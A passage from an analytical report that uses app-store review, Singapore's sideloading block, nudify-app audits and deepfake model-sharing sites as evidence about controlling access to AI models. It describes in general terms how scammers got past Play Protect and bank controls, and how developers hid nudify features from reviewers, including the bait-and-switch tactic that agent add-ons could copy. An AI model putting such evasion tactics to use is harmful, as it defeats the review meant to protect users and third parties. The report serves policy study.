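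Country and phone age are easier to examine. In the five largest Android markets, devices with apps from outside Play were between 7 and 11 times as likely to have a harmful app as devices that only used Play, so the worldwide multiple of eight isn't explained by sideloading being more common in countries with more malware. Older phones had more malware, with harmful apps on 0.65% of devices running the oldest version of Android that Google listed and 0.18% of those running the newest. But even if every sideloading phone had run the oldest version and every other phone the newest, age alone would have made sideloading phones only 3.6 times as likely to have a harmful app.

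*ModZoo* (Saavedra, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) compares modified apps with their originals on Google Play. It collected 146,162 apps in late 2022 from 13 markets that specialise in modified apps, such as games with unlimited coins or a music service without its subscription fee. The study matched most of these to their originals and looked up both on VirusTotal. Antivirus engines flagged 8.59% of the apps with altered code, compared with 0.93% of the originals that were still on Play.

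The second figure makes Play look slightly better than it should, because Google had already removed some of the worst originals. Engines flagged 6.72% of the 13% of originals that were no longer available. With those originals and all the apps from the modified-app markets included, the rates are 6.82% for the modified-app markets and 1.70% for the originals, a multiple of four. Four is the fairer multiple for Play's initial review, because people who downloaded the bad originals before Google removed them were still exposed to them. The multiple of nine also includes the benefit of later removals.

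Antivirus engines flagged only 0.51% of the apps in these markets whose code nobody had altered, no more than on Play. The danger came from third parties changing the code, not from distribution outside the official store itself. That favours checking that an app comes from its original developer, which would catch most of this tampering without any review of content. It would not catch a developer who was malicious from the start.

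Google Play is unavailable in China, so ordinary phone owners there have to use other stores. *Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) examined more than six million apps from Play and 16 Chinese stores in August 2017. On Play, 2.1% of apps were flagged by at least ten antivirus engines. In the Chinese stores, the share ranged from 4.7% at Huawei's to 24% at PC Online, and it exceeded 10% in 11 of the 16.

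Nearly all of these stores claimed to vet apps before publishing them. The researchers could find no such policy for two stores, including PC Online, which had the worst record. But Tencent's store claimed to inspect its apps by hand, and antivirus engines still flagged 11% of its catalogue. A store's description of its review process is therefore weak evidence of how well the process works.

These rates describe the apps that stores offered, which may differ a lot from the apps people installed. Across the 17 stores, the most popular 1% of apps usually accounted for more than 80% of downloads. If the flagged apps were mostly obscure, the typical customer's risk of installing one was much lower than these rates suggest.

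None of these comparisons shows what happens when the same people lose access to a channel. Studying a rule change, such as Singapore's blocking of risky installations, comes closer.

### Who decides what counts as malware

Kotzias and colleagues found unwanted apps on 18.3% of devices, about 40 times the 0.45% that Google reported for the previous year. Some of this gap arises because the researchers counted every encounter over four months, while Google counted apps present at a routine scan. Google also left out apps that owners had chosen to keep after a warning, and put "mobile unwanted software", such as apps that collect phone numbers without consent, in a separate category.

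The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. When Wang and colleagues counted every app flagged by at least one antivirus engine, Huawei's store ranked worst of all 17, with 57% of its apps flagged. With a threshold of ten engines, it ranked best among the Chinese stores. Two years later, with a threshold of four, it ranked worst among the ten leading markets in the antivirus data.

Some flagged apps may be harmless. The second most widespread family in the antivirus data, found on 577,000 devices, was jiagu, a tool for disguising an app's code. Both malware authors and honest developers use such tools. One large Chinese store, 360 Market, requires developers to use a tool of that name, so an app could be flagged for following the store's rules. This would make alternative markets look riskier than they are.

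Disagreements about advertising, by contrast, make Play look worse. Several engines flag advertising code from InMobi, a company that has leaked users' data in the past but is also one of Google's preferred partners. Some of the unwanted apps counted as getting past Play's review may therefore be apps that Google knowingly allows. All these measures also miss apps that harm someone other than the phone's owner. For example, antivirus companies have little reason to flag an AI "nudify" app, which makes fake nude pictures of other people.

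### What review misses

Harmful apps that pass review can stay in a store for months. *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini) tracked harmful apps on 11.7 million devices between January 2019 and February 2020. On average, these apps lasted 77 days on Google Play and 34 days in other markets. The ten largest families of harmful apps on Google Play each averaged at least 115 days.

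The researchers could not look inside the stores, so they measured the time between the first and last installation of each app on their sample of phones. An app that few people install will seem to disappear early, even if the store never removes it. Both averages are therefore lower bounds, and because far more people in the sample used Play, the average for the other markets is probably further below the true figure. This means the averages do not show that the other markets remove malware twice as fast.

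Other evidence suggests that Play removes harmful apps more thoroughly. Shen and colleagues report that it removed 74,000 of the 81,000 harmful apps they observed there. Wang and colleagues checked the stores in their study again after eight months. Play had removed 84% of the apps that antivirus engines had flagged, the best Chinese store 43%, and PC Online 0.01%. Removal from Play also did little to prompt removal elsewhere. Of 11,623 flagged apps that Play had removed and that Chinese stores also carried, more than 70% were still available in at least one Chinese store.

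Some malware passes review because the app's developer doesn't know it is there. Most of the trojans that people downloaded from Play in 2018 belonged to a family that Google calls Idle Coconut. It came inside a ready-made software component that legitimate developers added to their apps, and it secretly routed other people's internet traffic through the phone. XcodeGhost similarly reached Apple's App Store inside the apps of unsuspecting developers, who had used a tampered copy of Apple's programming tool. Identity checks don't catch this kind of malware, because the developers are who they claim to be.

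Apps can also change after a store admits them. Shen and colleagues found 1,349 apps on Play whose successive versions belonged to different families of harmful software. These apps lasted an average of 250 days. Some developers may only have switched advertising components, but a store that reviews only the first version carefully would miss either kind of change.

Removing an app from the store does not delete it from people's phones. Owners kept harmful apps for an average of 24 days after their antivirus detected them, partly because Android does not let antivirus software delete an app without the owner's consent. Backups prolong the problem. Samsung's tool for moving to a new phone carried 14,038 harmful apps onto 35,557 devices, where they stayed for an average of 93 days.

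Apple argues that when one store removes a malicious app, the app moves to another. Shen and colleagues observed only about 2,450 such moves into the six largest markets, among 197,000 harmful apps. The true number may be higher, because a slightly altered copy might not count as the same app. Apps that moved into the Xiaomi, Samsung and Oppo stores reached between 9% and 25% as many devices as they had in the previous store, while those that moved into Google Play reached three times as many.

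These percentages roughly measure *q*, the substitute quality in the earlier formula, for malware authors. *q* was low when they had to use a small store and above 1 when they got into the largest one. The sample contains few phones from some countries where the smaller stores are popular, so the low values may be underestimates.

Apple's own controls have also failed. Apple lets large organisations distribute private apps to their employees without App Store review, using a certificate that it issues only after checking the organisation. Criminals bought such certificates on the black market. One group used them to install Goontact, a spying app, on the iPhones of people it had lured with offers of video sex chats, and then blackmailed them. In 2019 Apple revoked Facebook's certificate because the company had used it to give members of the public, some as young as 13, an app that collected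 their browsing history and messages. Apple had correctly verified Facebook's identity, but the company still broke the conditions of access.

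## What happened when rules on app installation changed

When the rules on app installation change, the same country can be compared before and after. Singapore has the best record of such a change. Its police regularly publish figures on "malware-enabled scams", and in February 2024 Singapore became the first country where Google blocked certain sideloaded apps outright.

These scams often begin with an advertisement. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On The Prevalence Of Malware Scams Affecting Android Users* (2025) describes victims who saw offers on Facebook or TikTok, left their contact details and heard from a scammer on WhatsApp. The scammer asked for a small deposit through a link, and the payment page captured the victim's card or bank details. When the payment seemed to fail, the scammer sent an app and claimed it would solve the problem. The app gave the scammer remote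 access to the phone and to the one-time passwords that arrived by text message.

### How the block works

Google's pilot screened apps at installation. Play Protect first checks whether the app came from a web browser, a messaging app or a file manager, then reads the permissions it declares (Google, 2026). The pilot looked for four: receiving text messages, reading text messages, reading notifications, and using Android's accessibility services, which help people with disabilities but also let an app read the screen and press buttons. If an app from one of those sources requests any of the four, Play Protect stops the installation and tells the owner why. Google said it focused on these sources because over 95% of malicious installations came from them (Tech Wire Asia, 2024). That figure presumably refers to serious fraud malware, since Google Play delivered most of the unwanted apps in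 the antivirus records.

The block works without recognising a particular piece of malware, which is useful because scammers can buy ready-made kits. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that the country's Cyber Security Agency analysed two malicious Android apps and judged that they probably came from such a kit, which criminals customise slightly before use. A scanner that looks for known files may miss the customised version, but an app that steals passwords from text messages still has to request access to those messages. However, a legitimate app for backing up text messages requests the same access, so Play Protect would block it too.

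### The police figures

The table gives the number of malware-enabled scams in each half-year. Police first reported 95 cases for the first half of 2024 and later revised this to 99.

| Period | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2023 | 687 | 115 |
| July to December 2023 | 1,212 | 202 |
| January to June 2024 | 99 | 17 |
| July to December 2024 | 190 | 32 |
| January to June 2025 | 363 | 61 |
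| July to December 2025 | at most 554 | at most 92 |
| January to June 2026 | at most 353 | at most 59 |

The last two rows are upper limits because police stopped publishing the number of malware-enabled scams. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* gives no total, even in its annexes. It lists the ten most common types of scam, and the tenth had 917 cases, so there can't have been more than 917 malware-enabled scams. The 2025 total was therefore between 363 and 917, compared with 289 in 2024 and 1,899 in 2023. The limit for 2026 comes from the same kind of list.

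### How much of the fall was due to the block

Cases fell by 92% between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2024. The pilot began in the middle of that period, but most of the fall must have come earlier. At the average rate for late 2023, there would have been about 200 cases in January 2024 alone, twice as many as police recorded in the whole first half of that year. Google announced the pilot after January and planned to extend the block to users gradually, so the monthly number had at least halved before the block existed. Police date the start of the decline to late 2023.

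The pilot may still have reduced cases further from spring, or kept them from rising again. Monthly figures could show whether the decline steepened when the block began, but the police briefs don't include them.

Several other changes could also explain the fall. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* attributes it largely to measures by the government, banks and telephone companies, without estimating how much each contributed. The Edge Singapore reports that banks added anti-malware features. In November 2023 banks also introduced Money Lock, which lets customers block online transfers from part of their savings. The timing is consistent with the fall, although Money Lock should reduce the amount stolen more than the number of thefts. Police also credited the Central Provident Fund, the national pension scheme, which had introduced a withdrawal lock and a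 12-hour wait before certain account changes take effect. The fund didn't cut its daily limit for online withdrawals from S$200,000 to S$50,000 until September 2024, so that change can't explain the earlier fall.

Arrests may also have helped to prolong the decline. Commsrisk reports that Malaysian police arrested two men suspected of running the servers behind Android malware, after a seven-month investigation that also led to arrests in Hong Kong and the closure of a scam call centre in Taiwan. If a few groups were responsible for most of the scams, removing one could have had a large effect. But these arrests came too late to start the decline, because the article reporting them already gives the full total for 2023.

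The number of blocked installations doesn't settle the matter, because it didn't reflect the resurgence in scams. *200k Android devices could have been left vulnerable since Feb* (Chia, 2024) reports about 900,000 blocked attempts on more than 200,000 devices by mid-August 2024. By December the total was 1.6 million attempts on 370,000 devices, involving 25,000 different apps. *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Mobile Security Roundtable* (Tan, 2025) reports 2.49 million attempts on 550,000 devices by June 2025. The rate stayed at roughly 150,000 to 170,000 attempts a month, while the number of scams nearly doubled from one half-year to the next and then nearly doubled again.

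The number of blocked attempts also greatly exceeds any plausible number of scams prevented. If the pilot caused the entire drop of 1,610 cases from 2023 to 2024, it blocked about 1,000 attempts, on some 230 devices, for every reported scam it prevented. The true ratio could be lower, because some victims never go to the police and scams might have kept growing without the block. But most of the devices' owners were probably not about to lose their savings. Some may have been installing legitimate apps, though Google has not published how many.

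### One theft of S$125 million

Losses from malware-enabled scams rose by 279% in 2024, to S$129.1 million, even though the number of cases fell by 85%. A single cryptocurrency theft accounted for about S$125.0 million of the losses. The victim clicked on a link to a fake job interview and followed an instruction to run a script on a laptop, so the police category covers more than malicious Android apps. No rule about phone apps could have prevented this theft.

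Without it, losses fell 88%, from S$34.1 million in 2023 to about S$4.1 million in 2024, similar to the fall in cases. The average loss fell from S$18,000 to about S$14,000.

The same theft distorts the next comparison in the opposite direction. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) reports that losses fell by 95.6%, from S$125.4 million in the first half of 2024 to S$5.5 million in the first half of 2025. Without the cryptocurrency theft, losses rose more than tenfold, from roughly S$0.4 million to S$5.5 million.

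### How the scammers came back

Police link the resurgence in 2025 to ADB, the tool developers use to control an Android phone from a computer. Scammers persuaded victims to turn on ADB, then used it to gain remote access and get around the banks' anti-malware features. Some victims also installed a virtual private network from Google Play at the scammer's request, which made the connection easier. In other cases, scammers persuaded victims to switch off Play Protect before sending them the malicious app. Google's later rule against switching off Play Protect during a phone call would not necessarily help someone following written instructions on WhatsApp.

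Tan, a Singaporean minister, cited the misuse of ADB as an example of how attackers "pivot". This is tactical displacement, and we can roughly estimate its size from the police figures. The number of cases fell by 1,113 from the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2024. A year later it had risen by 264, or 24% of the fall. The second half of 2023 may have been an unusual peak, however. Measured from the first half of that year, the fall was 588, and the later rise was 45% of it. The share of blocked harm that returns by another route, which is *d* × *q* in the formula for gated access, was therefore perhaps between a quarter and a half for these offenders after one year.

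That estimate includes only scammers who kept using malware. It is based on the assumptions that the whole recovery came from scammers who found a way round the controls and that scams would otherwise have stayed at their 2023 level. For AI misuse, the share could easily be higher, because switching to another model doesn't require a victim's cooperation.

The recovery seems not to have continued at the same pace. Banks responded to the misuse of ADB, and the number of cases in the first half of 2026 was at most 353, slightly below the year before, and may have been far lower. Each control therefore worked for some months, until scammers learned to avoid it and somebody added another. A measurement taken soon after a control begins will tend to overstate its lasting effect, and the same applies to a new access control on an AI model.

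### Did they move to other scams?

Scammers who gave up malware may have switched to other kinds of scam. In 2024, malware-enabled scams fell by 1,610 while all scams rose from 46,563 to 51,501, which means other scams rose by about 6,500. That rise is about four times the fall in malware-enabled scams, and the totals would look much the same whether all the malware scammers had switched or none had. Scams had also grown by 47% in 2023, before the block, so some increase was likely anyway.

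The 2025 figures are a reason to doubt the apparent pattern. Malware-enabled scams rose that year, while all scams fell to 37,308. Scammers returning to malware would explain little of the decline in other scams, which fell by more than 14,000 while malware-enabled scams rose by at most 628. A much larger factor was driving the total, and it may well have been driving it in 2024 too.

Comparing malware scams with phishing alone is more informative, because phishing is probably the closest substitute. It also aims to capture bank details and one-time passwords, but uses a fake website instead of an app. Phishing cases rose from 5,938 in 2023 to 8,552 in 2024, an increase larger than the fall in malware scams. Excluding one cryptocurrency theft of S$33.8 million, phishing losses rose by about S$11 million. Malware losses, also excluding one exceptional case, fell by S$30 million. So even if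 former malware scammers caused the entire increase in phishing, they replaced only 38% of the money they no longer took through malware. They might have made up the rest through other scams, such as fake investments, where the average victim lost S$47,000.

Some scammers now use the official stores. In both the 2025 annual brief and the 2026 mid-year brief, police warned about fake investment apps in these stores that display invented profits so that victims will send more money. Such an app doesn't need to read text messages or take over the phone, because victims transfer the money themselves. It could therefore pass a check for dangerous permissions, and a reviewer who doesn't know the investments are fake may see nothing wrong with it.

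In 2025, victims made the transfers themselves in 81.8% of scam cases in Singapore. Malware-enabled scams were most common in 2023, when they made up 4% of all scams and 5% of losses. Blocking every malicious app that year would therefore have reduced scams and losses by at most 5%. The effect is small because *m* in the formula, the share of misuse that depends on the controlled channel, is low.

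The boundary between malware scams and impersonation scams has also become less clear. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Malware-Enabled Scams On Android Devices Targeting Senior Citizens* (2026) describes scammers who advertised activities for older people and sent those who responded an app that supposedly listed the activities. Some victims later found that ScamShield, the government's scam-detection app, had disappeared from their phones. A caller posing as an official then told them that an illegal app had compromised the phone, and instructed them to transfer money or hand over gold to help the police. The malware made the story believable, but the victims handed over the money themselves. Police reported at least eight such cases between 1 April and mid-June 2026, with losses of S$69,000. They describe these as impersonation scams that involve malware, so it isn't certain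 which category they are counted under in the statistics. If they are counted as impersonation, part of the apparent decline in malware-enabled scams could come from how cases are classified.

### From one country to 185 markets

Google has since extended the block to 185 markets. In April 2026 it announced that all Android users in Malaysia now had it.

Because the block reached different countries at different times, researchers could run a better test by comparing malware scams in countries that already had it with those in countries that did not yet have it. If cases fell soon after the block arrived in each country, but not in countries still without it, local bank measures and arrests would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would require monthly police figures that separate malware from other fraud. No such study appears to exist.

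### Developer verification

Android's wider developer verification has applied in Singapore and three other countries since 30 September 2026. By early December, neither Google nor any of the four governments appeared to have published results. Singapore's latest police figures end in June. If police keep to the schedule of the past two years, they will publish figures for the rest of 2026 in late February 2027. Those figures would include only the first three months under the new rule, and police may again leave out the number of malware-enabled scams.

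There is also little reason to expect a large effect so soon. The first phase applies to participating stores, while Singapore's scammers mostly send their apps through WhatsApp. The requirement won't cover apps sent that way until Google extends it to all sources in 2027. Even then, ADB will remain exempt, and scammers have already learned to exploit it. Other changes will make the results hard to interpret. In July 2026 Singapore introduced a new login for Singpass, its national digital identity, that is harder to steal through phishing. In August it imposed stricter anti-scam rules on social media, messaging and shopping services.

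Singapore's experience with other identity checks gives some idea of what verification might achieve. Buyers of SIM cards must register their identity, yet scammers still obtain cards through shell companies and people who sign up on their behalf. Police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines in 2025. One man agreed, for S$2,400, to let a stranger control his Singpass account. The stranger used it to open two bank accounts, which received more than S$337,000. A payment of S$2,400 is a minor expense for a profitable scam, and a scammer who registered as an app developer under a borrowed identity could target many victims before Google closed the account.

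Checks on advertisers have had more encouraging results. Meta now verifies everyone who advertises on Facebook in Singapore against government-issued identification. Scam cases on Facebook were about 38% lower in July to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because scams of all kinds fell by 28% over the year.

Some scammers may have moved to TikTok, which the same government code of practice did not cover until September 2025. Based on the shares in the two annual briefs, cases starting on Facebook fell by about 3,500 in 2025, while those starting on TikTok rose by about 740. If TikTok's whole increase came from scammers leaving Facebook, it offset about a fifth of Facebook's decrease. In the first half of 2026, after the code had begun to apply to TikTok, cases there fell by 16%. This is consistent with the rules having an effect,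 but scams were falling in general and TikTok had to do more than check identities.

For AI developers, advertisers may be a closer comparison than SIM cards. An advertiser has to keep using an account that the platform monitors, and the platform can act on a complaint within hours. A telephone company learns much less about how a SIM card's owner behaves. This suggests that an identity check is more useful when the company also monitors use, which it can do with a hosted AI model but not with an app already on someone's phone.

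### The opening of the iPhone in the European Union

In March 2024 Apple began allowing other app stores on iPhones in the European Union to comply with the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. This loosened control over installation, the reverse of what happened in Singapore. If curated distribution prevents a lot of malware, infections should have risen.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of malware rates on European iPhones before and after the rules changed, or between Apple's store and its new competitors. Apple's count of blocked attempts to install or launch unapproved apps can't substitute for one, because it doesn't show how many of the apps were harmful.

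Evidence is lacking partly because iOS prevents an app from inspecting the other apps on the phone, so antivirus companies can't gather the kind of records that Kotzias and colleagues used for Android. Apple could collect them much more easily, but it opposed the change and has an interest in how the results look. An independent study would probably need Apple to share its data with outside researchers.

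Even with good data, the effect might be too small to notice. Suppose 1% of app installations on European iPhones come from the new stores, and each is 2.4 times as likely to be harmful as one from the App Store, which was the multiple for alternative Android markets. The new stores' extra risk would then account for 1.4% of harmful installations, and ordinary monthly variation could easily hide a change that small. If the new stores were 19 times as risky, like Android files installed by hand, the share would be 15%. The absence of any obvious wave of iPhone malware in Europe is some evidence against a very large effect, but almost none against a small one.

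The European change is also a weaker test of open distribution than it seems, because Apple still checks every app that the other stores offer and blocks apps it has not approved. Apple lost its position as the only app store but kept most of its power to keep out malware. If a future study finds no increase in infections, the most likely explanation may be that these checks work. We would learn little from that result about what would happen if people could install anything they liked, which is closer to the situation with open-weight AI models. To separate the effect of allowing other stores from the effect of removing the checks, researchers would need a country that had done both, and so far none has.

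## Audits of AI apps, models and add-ons on curated marketplaces

Nudify apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, resemble AI misuse more closely than malware does, because the person who installs one gets what they wanted and the harm falls on someone else. Apple and Google both ban these apps, so their stores are evidence of how well review works when the customer doesn't want protection.

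### Three searches of the app stores

The Tech Transparency Project, an American advocacy group, searched Google Play and the App Store for nudify apps three times in 2026. Its *Broken Promises*, published in January, describes the first search. Researchers entered terms such as "nudify" and "undress", tested dozens of the top results, and added apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They uploaded pictures of clothed, AI-generated women, then asked each app to undress them or to put their faces on nude bodies. They counted 55 offending apps on Google Play and 47 on the App Store. Because 38 were in both stores, the total was 64 different apps.

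The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* used a more systematic method in April, testing the top ten results for each of seven search terms. In October, the group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) repeated the test from four accounts in the name of a 13-year-old boy. The download and revenue figures come from AppMagic, an analytics firm.

| Report | How researchers found the apps | Apps counted | Downloads | Lifetime revenue |
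|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Searches for nudify apps, plus CNBC's list | 55 on Google Play, 47 on the App Store | 705 million | $117 million |
| April | Top 10 results for 7 terms | 20 of 49 on Google Play, 18 of 46 on the App Store | 483 million | $122 million |
| October | Top 15 results for 14 terms | 135 across both stores | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion |

The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up mainstream apps that most people use for things other than making fake nudes. The jump between April and October therefore doesn't show that nudify apps became ten times as popular. For the same reason, download counts are a poor measure of how many fake nudes people made.

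Only the April report shows what share of the tested apps broke the rules, about 40% in each store. This figure applies to the apps that someone looking for such an app would find, not to the whole store.

All three counts also include apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or lingerie. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes this about the October count. The group argues that such apps break Google's rule against degrading people. Kindroid, the maker of one of them, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content under any standard definition. Some of the apparent failures of review are therefore disagreements about the rule, but others are indisputable. For example, an app called Bodiva completely undressed the person in a test picture when the researchers tapped a template labelled "Show Off Body".

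By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", at least from the teenager's accounts, but the researchers still found 135 apps through other terms. Parental controls helped only partly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), the account with controls could still download 24 of the apps from Apple and 51 from Google. The controls rely on age ratings, which are based on what developers say about their own apps.

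### Face-swap apps without a filter

People can make fake nudes with face-swap apps that weren't built for that purpose. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, of which 155 worked and let users supply both the face and the body. They tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body in each of the 155, using four pairs of AI-generated images that covered men and women with lighter and darker skin. 109 apps (70%) made the swap for all four pairs, 16 refused some pairs, and 30 refused all four.

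On the App Store, 80% of the apps allowed every swap, compared with 59% on Google Play, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that policy may explain it, since Google required apps that generate content with AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule. If Apple's apps had matched Google's rate, about 27% fewer of them would have been unsafe. This is a rough estimate of the written rule's effect, and it is probably too high, because a search may bring up different kinds of app in each store. Even with the rule, most of the apps on Google Play had no effective filter.

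On 16 October 2026 Apple added a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" to its review guidelines, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could repeat the same four swaps in both stores next year and see whether Apple's share has fallen relative to Google's.

The study also shows that reviewers can't rely on an app's description or terms of service to judge whether it is safe. None of the 155 apps described itself as a nudify app. A third of the unsafe apps had terms of service that prohibited sexually explicit content, as did 37% of the safe ones, a difference too small to be meaningful. Popularity didn't predict safety either. A store has to run the apps to find the unsafe ones, but testing each app with four face swaps would add little work for companies that already review every submission.

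### Disguised apps and open advertisements

Some developers hide an app's ability to make sexual images even from a reviewer who runs the app. *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports on an investigation by AI Forensics, a non-profit research group. One app on Google Play offered new hairstyles and outfits to anyone who installed it from its store page. People who came through an advertisement on Meta's platforms could see a different interface, loaded from a website, that made sexual images.

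AI Forensics traced 444 related app records. On 11 September 2026, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. These figures don't give a removal rate, because the 444 were never all in the stores at once. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* that the apps were traced to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

Apple told WIRED that the apps had complied with its rules at review and that the developers changed the web content afterwards. Apple removed 19 of them after the magazine gave it the web domains involved. Apple's explanation is plausible, and a single check before publication can't catch later changes. Harmful updates also got past Google Play's review, but here the developer doesn't have to submit an update.

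But a hidden feature makes money only if customers hear about it. AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 advertisements since January 2026 in Meta's public ad library that matched the network's pattern. A store could follow the advertisements that lead to its own apps to see what customers see. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the domains and stopped 209 apps from advertising. The number of accounts suggests that losing one does an advertiser little harm. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a separate audit, attributes many of the advertisements it found to repeat offenders whom Meta could easily have detected.

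### What the stores removed and what came back

Both companies acted quickly after they were given lists of apps. In January Apple said it had removed 28 apps, although the Tech Transparency Project counted 27, and Google removed 31. Together these were just under 60% of the listings in the report. Apple warned other developers that it would remove their apps if they didn't fix them. It later restored two of the removed apps, according to Bonifield (2026). After the April report, Apple removed another 15 apps and Google removed seven.

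TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that the city's lawyers then sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five. Pal (2026), in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*, reports that Apple took down several. Apple issued its new guidelines three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings.

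Removal seems to depend mostly on outsiders searching for offending apps, although Google had already removed most of the disguised apps before WIRED got in touch. Without outside prompting, an app can stay up for a long time. Bodiva had been in Apple's store since February 2025 and was still there eleven months later, although its developer may have added the offending templates partway through.

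Enforcement also led some developers to restrict their apps, which counts of removals don't include. When the Tech Transparency Project retested three of January's apps in spring, DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, none still produced nudes, though all three produced bikini images. The Polish maker of AI Dress Up released a stricter Android version by 23 January, before the first report came out. Developers who earn money from a store listing have a reason to keep it, and some will add a filter to avoid removal, though three retests are too few to estimate how many.

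Removal also achieved less than it does with malware. Google can disable a malicious app on phones that already have it, but the nudify apps that Apple and Google removed in October kept working on the test phones. Removal therefore didn't stop people who had already installed the apps, presumably including those most likely to use them.

### Deepfake models on model-sharing sites

Anyone with a good graphics card can download an open-weight image model and run it at home instead of using an app. The model usually needs an add-on to depict a particular person reliably. The usual add-on is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of extra parameters trained on pictures of that person without changing the original model.

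*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that two large sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face, hosted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people. Nearly all were on Civitai. People had downloaded the variants about 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 times each. Of 2,000 examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

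These models were easy to find. Civitai let uploaders label them "Celebrity", and the researchers used the site's own software to retrieve every model with that label. The site already prohibited sexually explicit images of identifiable people, yet many models had descriptions and tags with words such as "porn" that indicated they were meant for making such images. The study identified those models by searching for these words, and Civitai could have done the same.

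In 2025, after the researchers had collected their data, Civitai banned all models of real people. The Oxford figures could serve as a baseline for testing the effect of curation, though several things could make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

The count depends on the "Celebrity" label. If uploaders stop using it, or give a model a code name, the count could drop to almost nothing while the models stay on the site. To find those models, researchers would need to recognise the people depicted, as Hawkins and colleagues did by hand for part of their sample. The supply was also growing before the ban, and it grew faster after Flux, a new open-weight image model, came out in August 2024. It would probably have kept growing without the ban, so a comparison with the last count before the ban would understate the effect.

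Re-hosting matters most. A copy of a banned model on another site is the same file, so for anyone who finds one, the substitute quality *q* is exactly 1. The benefit of the ban then depends on *d*, the share of blocked users who look for a copy and find one. To use invented numbers, if the ban stopped 95% of downloads and 40% of blocked users found a copy, harm from those models would fall by 57%. If 90% found one, it would fall by less than 10%. Malware authors who moved to a smaller app store usually reached far fewer phones, which is mildly encouraging, but Hugging Face is widely used. Two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion alone had 5 million downloads a month there.

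A ban does even less about copies that people already have, or about new targets. Hawkins and colleagues report that training a LoRA takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone who wants to target a classmate would have had to train one anyway, because no stranger is likely to have uploaded a model of that classmate. The ban mainly inconveniences people who want pictures of celebrities and can't or won't train a model themselves.

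Hugging Face prohibits sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent. WIRED asked the company how it enforces this rule and got no answer. Some pages promoting nudify services disappeared after the magazine made contact, but it is unclear whether that was the reason. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) found about 7,200 projects in a search for "deepfake" on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. The most popular was DeepFaceLab, whose creators also built the largest website for deepfake pornography. Another project, FaceSwap, has a stated policy of "zero tolerance" for sexual content but no technical barrier against it.

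So the app stores enforce their rules more actively than these model-sharing sites appear to. They can also do more, because most of the face-swap apps whose privacy policies disclosed where pictures were processed used the developer's servers, where the developer can add a filter at any time. Once someone has downloaded a model, neither its creator nor the sharing site can add one.

### Custom chatbots and add-ons for AI agents

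Companion apps let users design a chatbot, in some cases from a photograph of a real person. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that there are almost 500 of them in app stores and describes research finding that many don't adequately protect people from becoming somebody's "virtual crush". Grace Brigham, one of the researchers, said the apps seem to rely on affected people reporting the problem. This is a weak safeguard because people usually won't find out that someone has turned their photograph into a private chatbot.

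The results for malware are a better guide than those for nudify apps when an AI agent add-on harms the person who installs it. But the trick behind the disguised apps would work just as well for these add-ons, because one that fetches its instructions from a website can be harmless on the day of the review and harmful a week later. To guard against this, a registry would have to run add-ons again after approval or refuse those that load instructions from outside.

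### Detection, money and missing complaints

The Tech Transparency Project argues that the app store companies may have been less than vigilant because they take a share of the revenue. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, joined a coalition of 55 groups that accused the stores of "driving and profiting from" deepfake abuse and asked state attorneys general to sue.

The sums don't support the simplest version of this argument. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases. January's apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, so the two companies' combined share was at most $35 million, which is trivial for either. Their share of October's $3.9 billion could be almost $1.2 billion, but most of that presumably comes from people who pay for ordinary photo and video editing and would keep paying if the apps had nudity filters. Unsafe face-swap apps were also considerably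 more common in Apple's store, even though both companies charge commission.

Difficulty of detection explains why the stores missed the disguised apps, but it explains few of the other cases. In April, an ad that Apple had sold was the top search result for "deepfake", and the app it promoted did not block a request to put a clothed woman's face on a topless body. Google showed a row of sponsored apps that included one with a template called "AI remove clothes" and another for "forced sex". A reviewer could have found these features just by opening the apps. In a few cases, the developer's own software had detected the nudity. AI Dress Up, for example, blurred its picture and warned of adult content, then prompted the user to tap to see it.

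Apple declined to comment in April. Google said that when people report violations, "we investigate and take appropriate action". Neither company explained what it does with the money it collects from apps that break its rules. In October Apple said it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review, a tactic it called "bait-and-switch".

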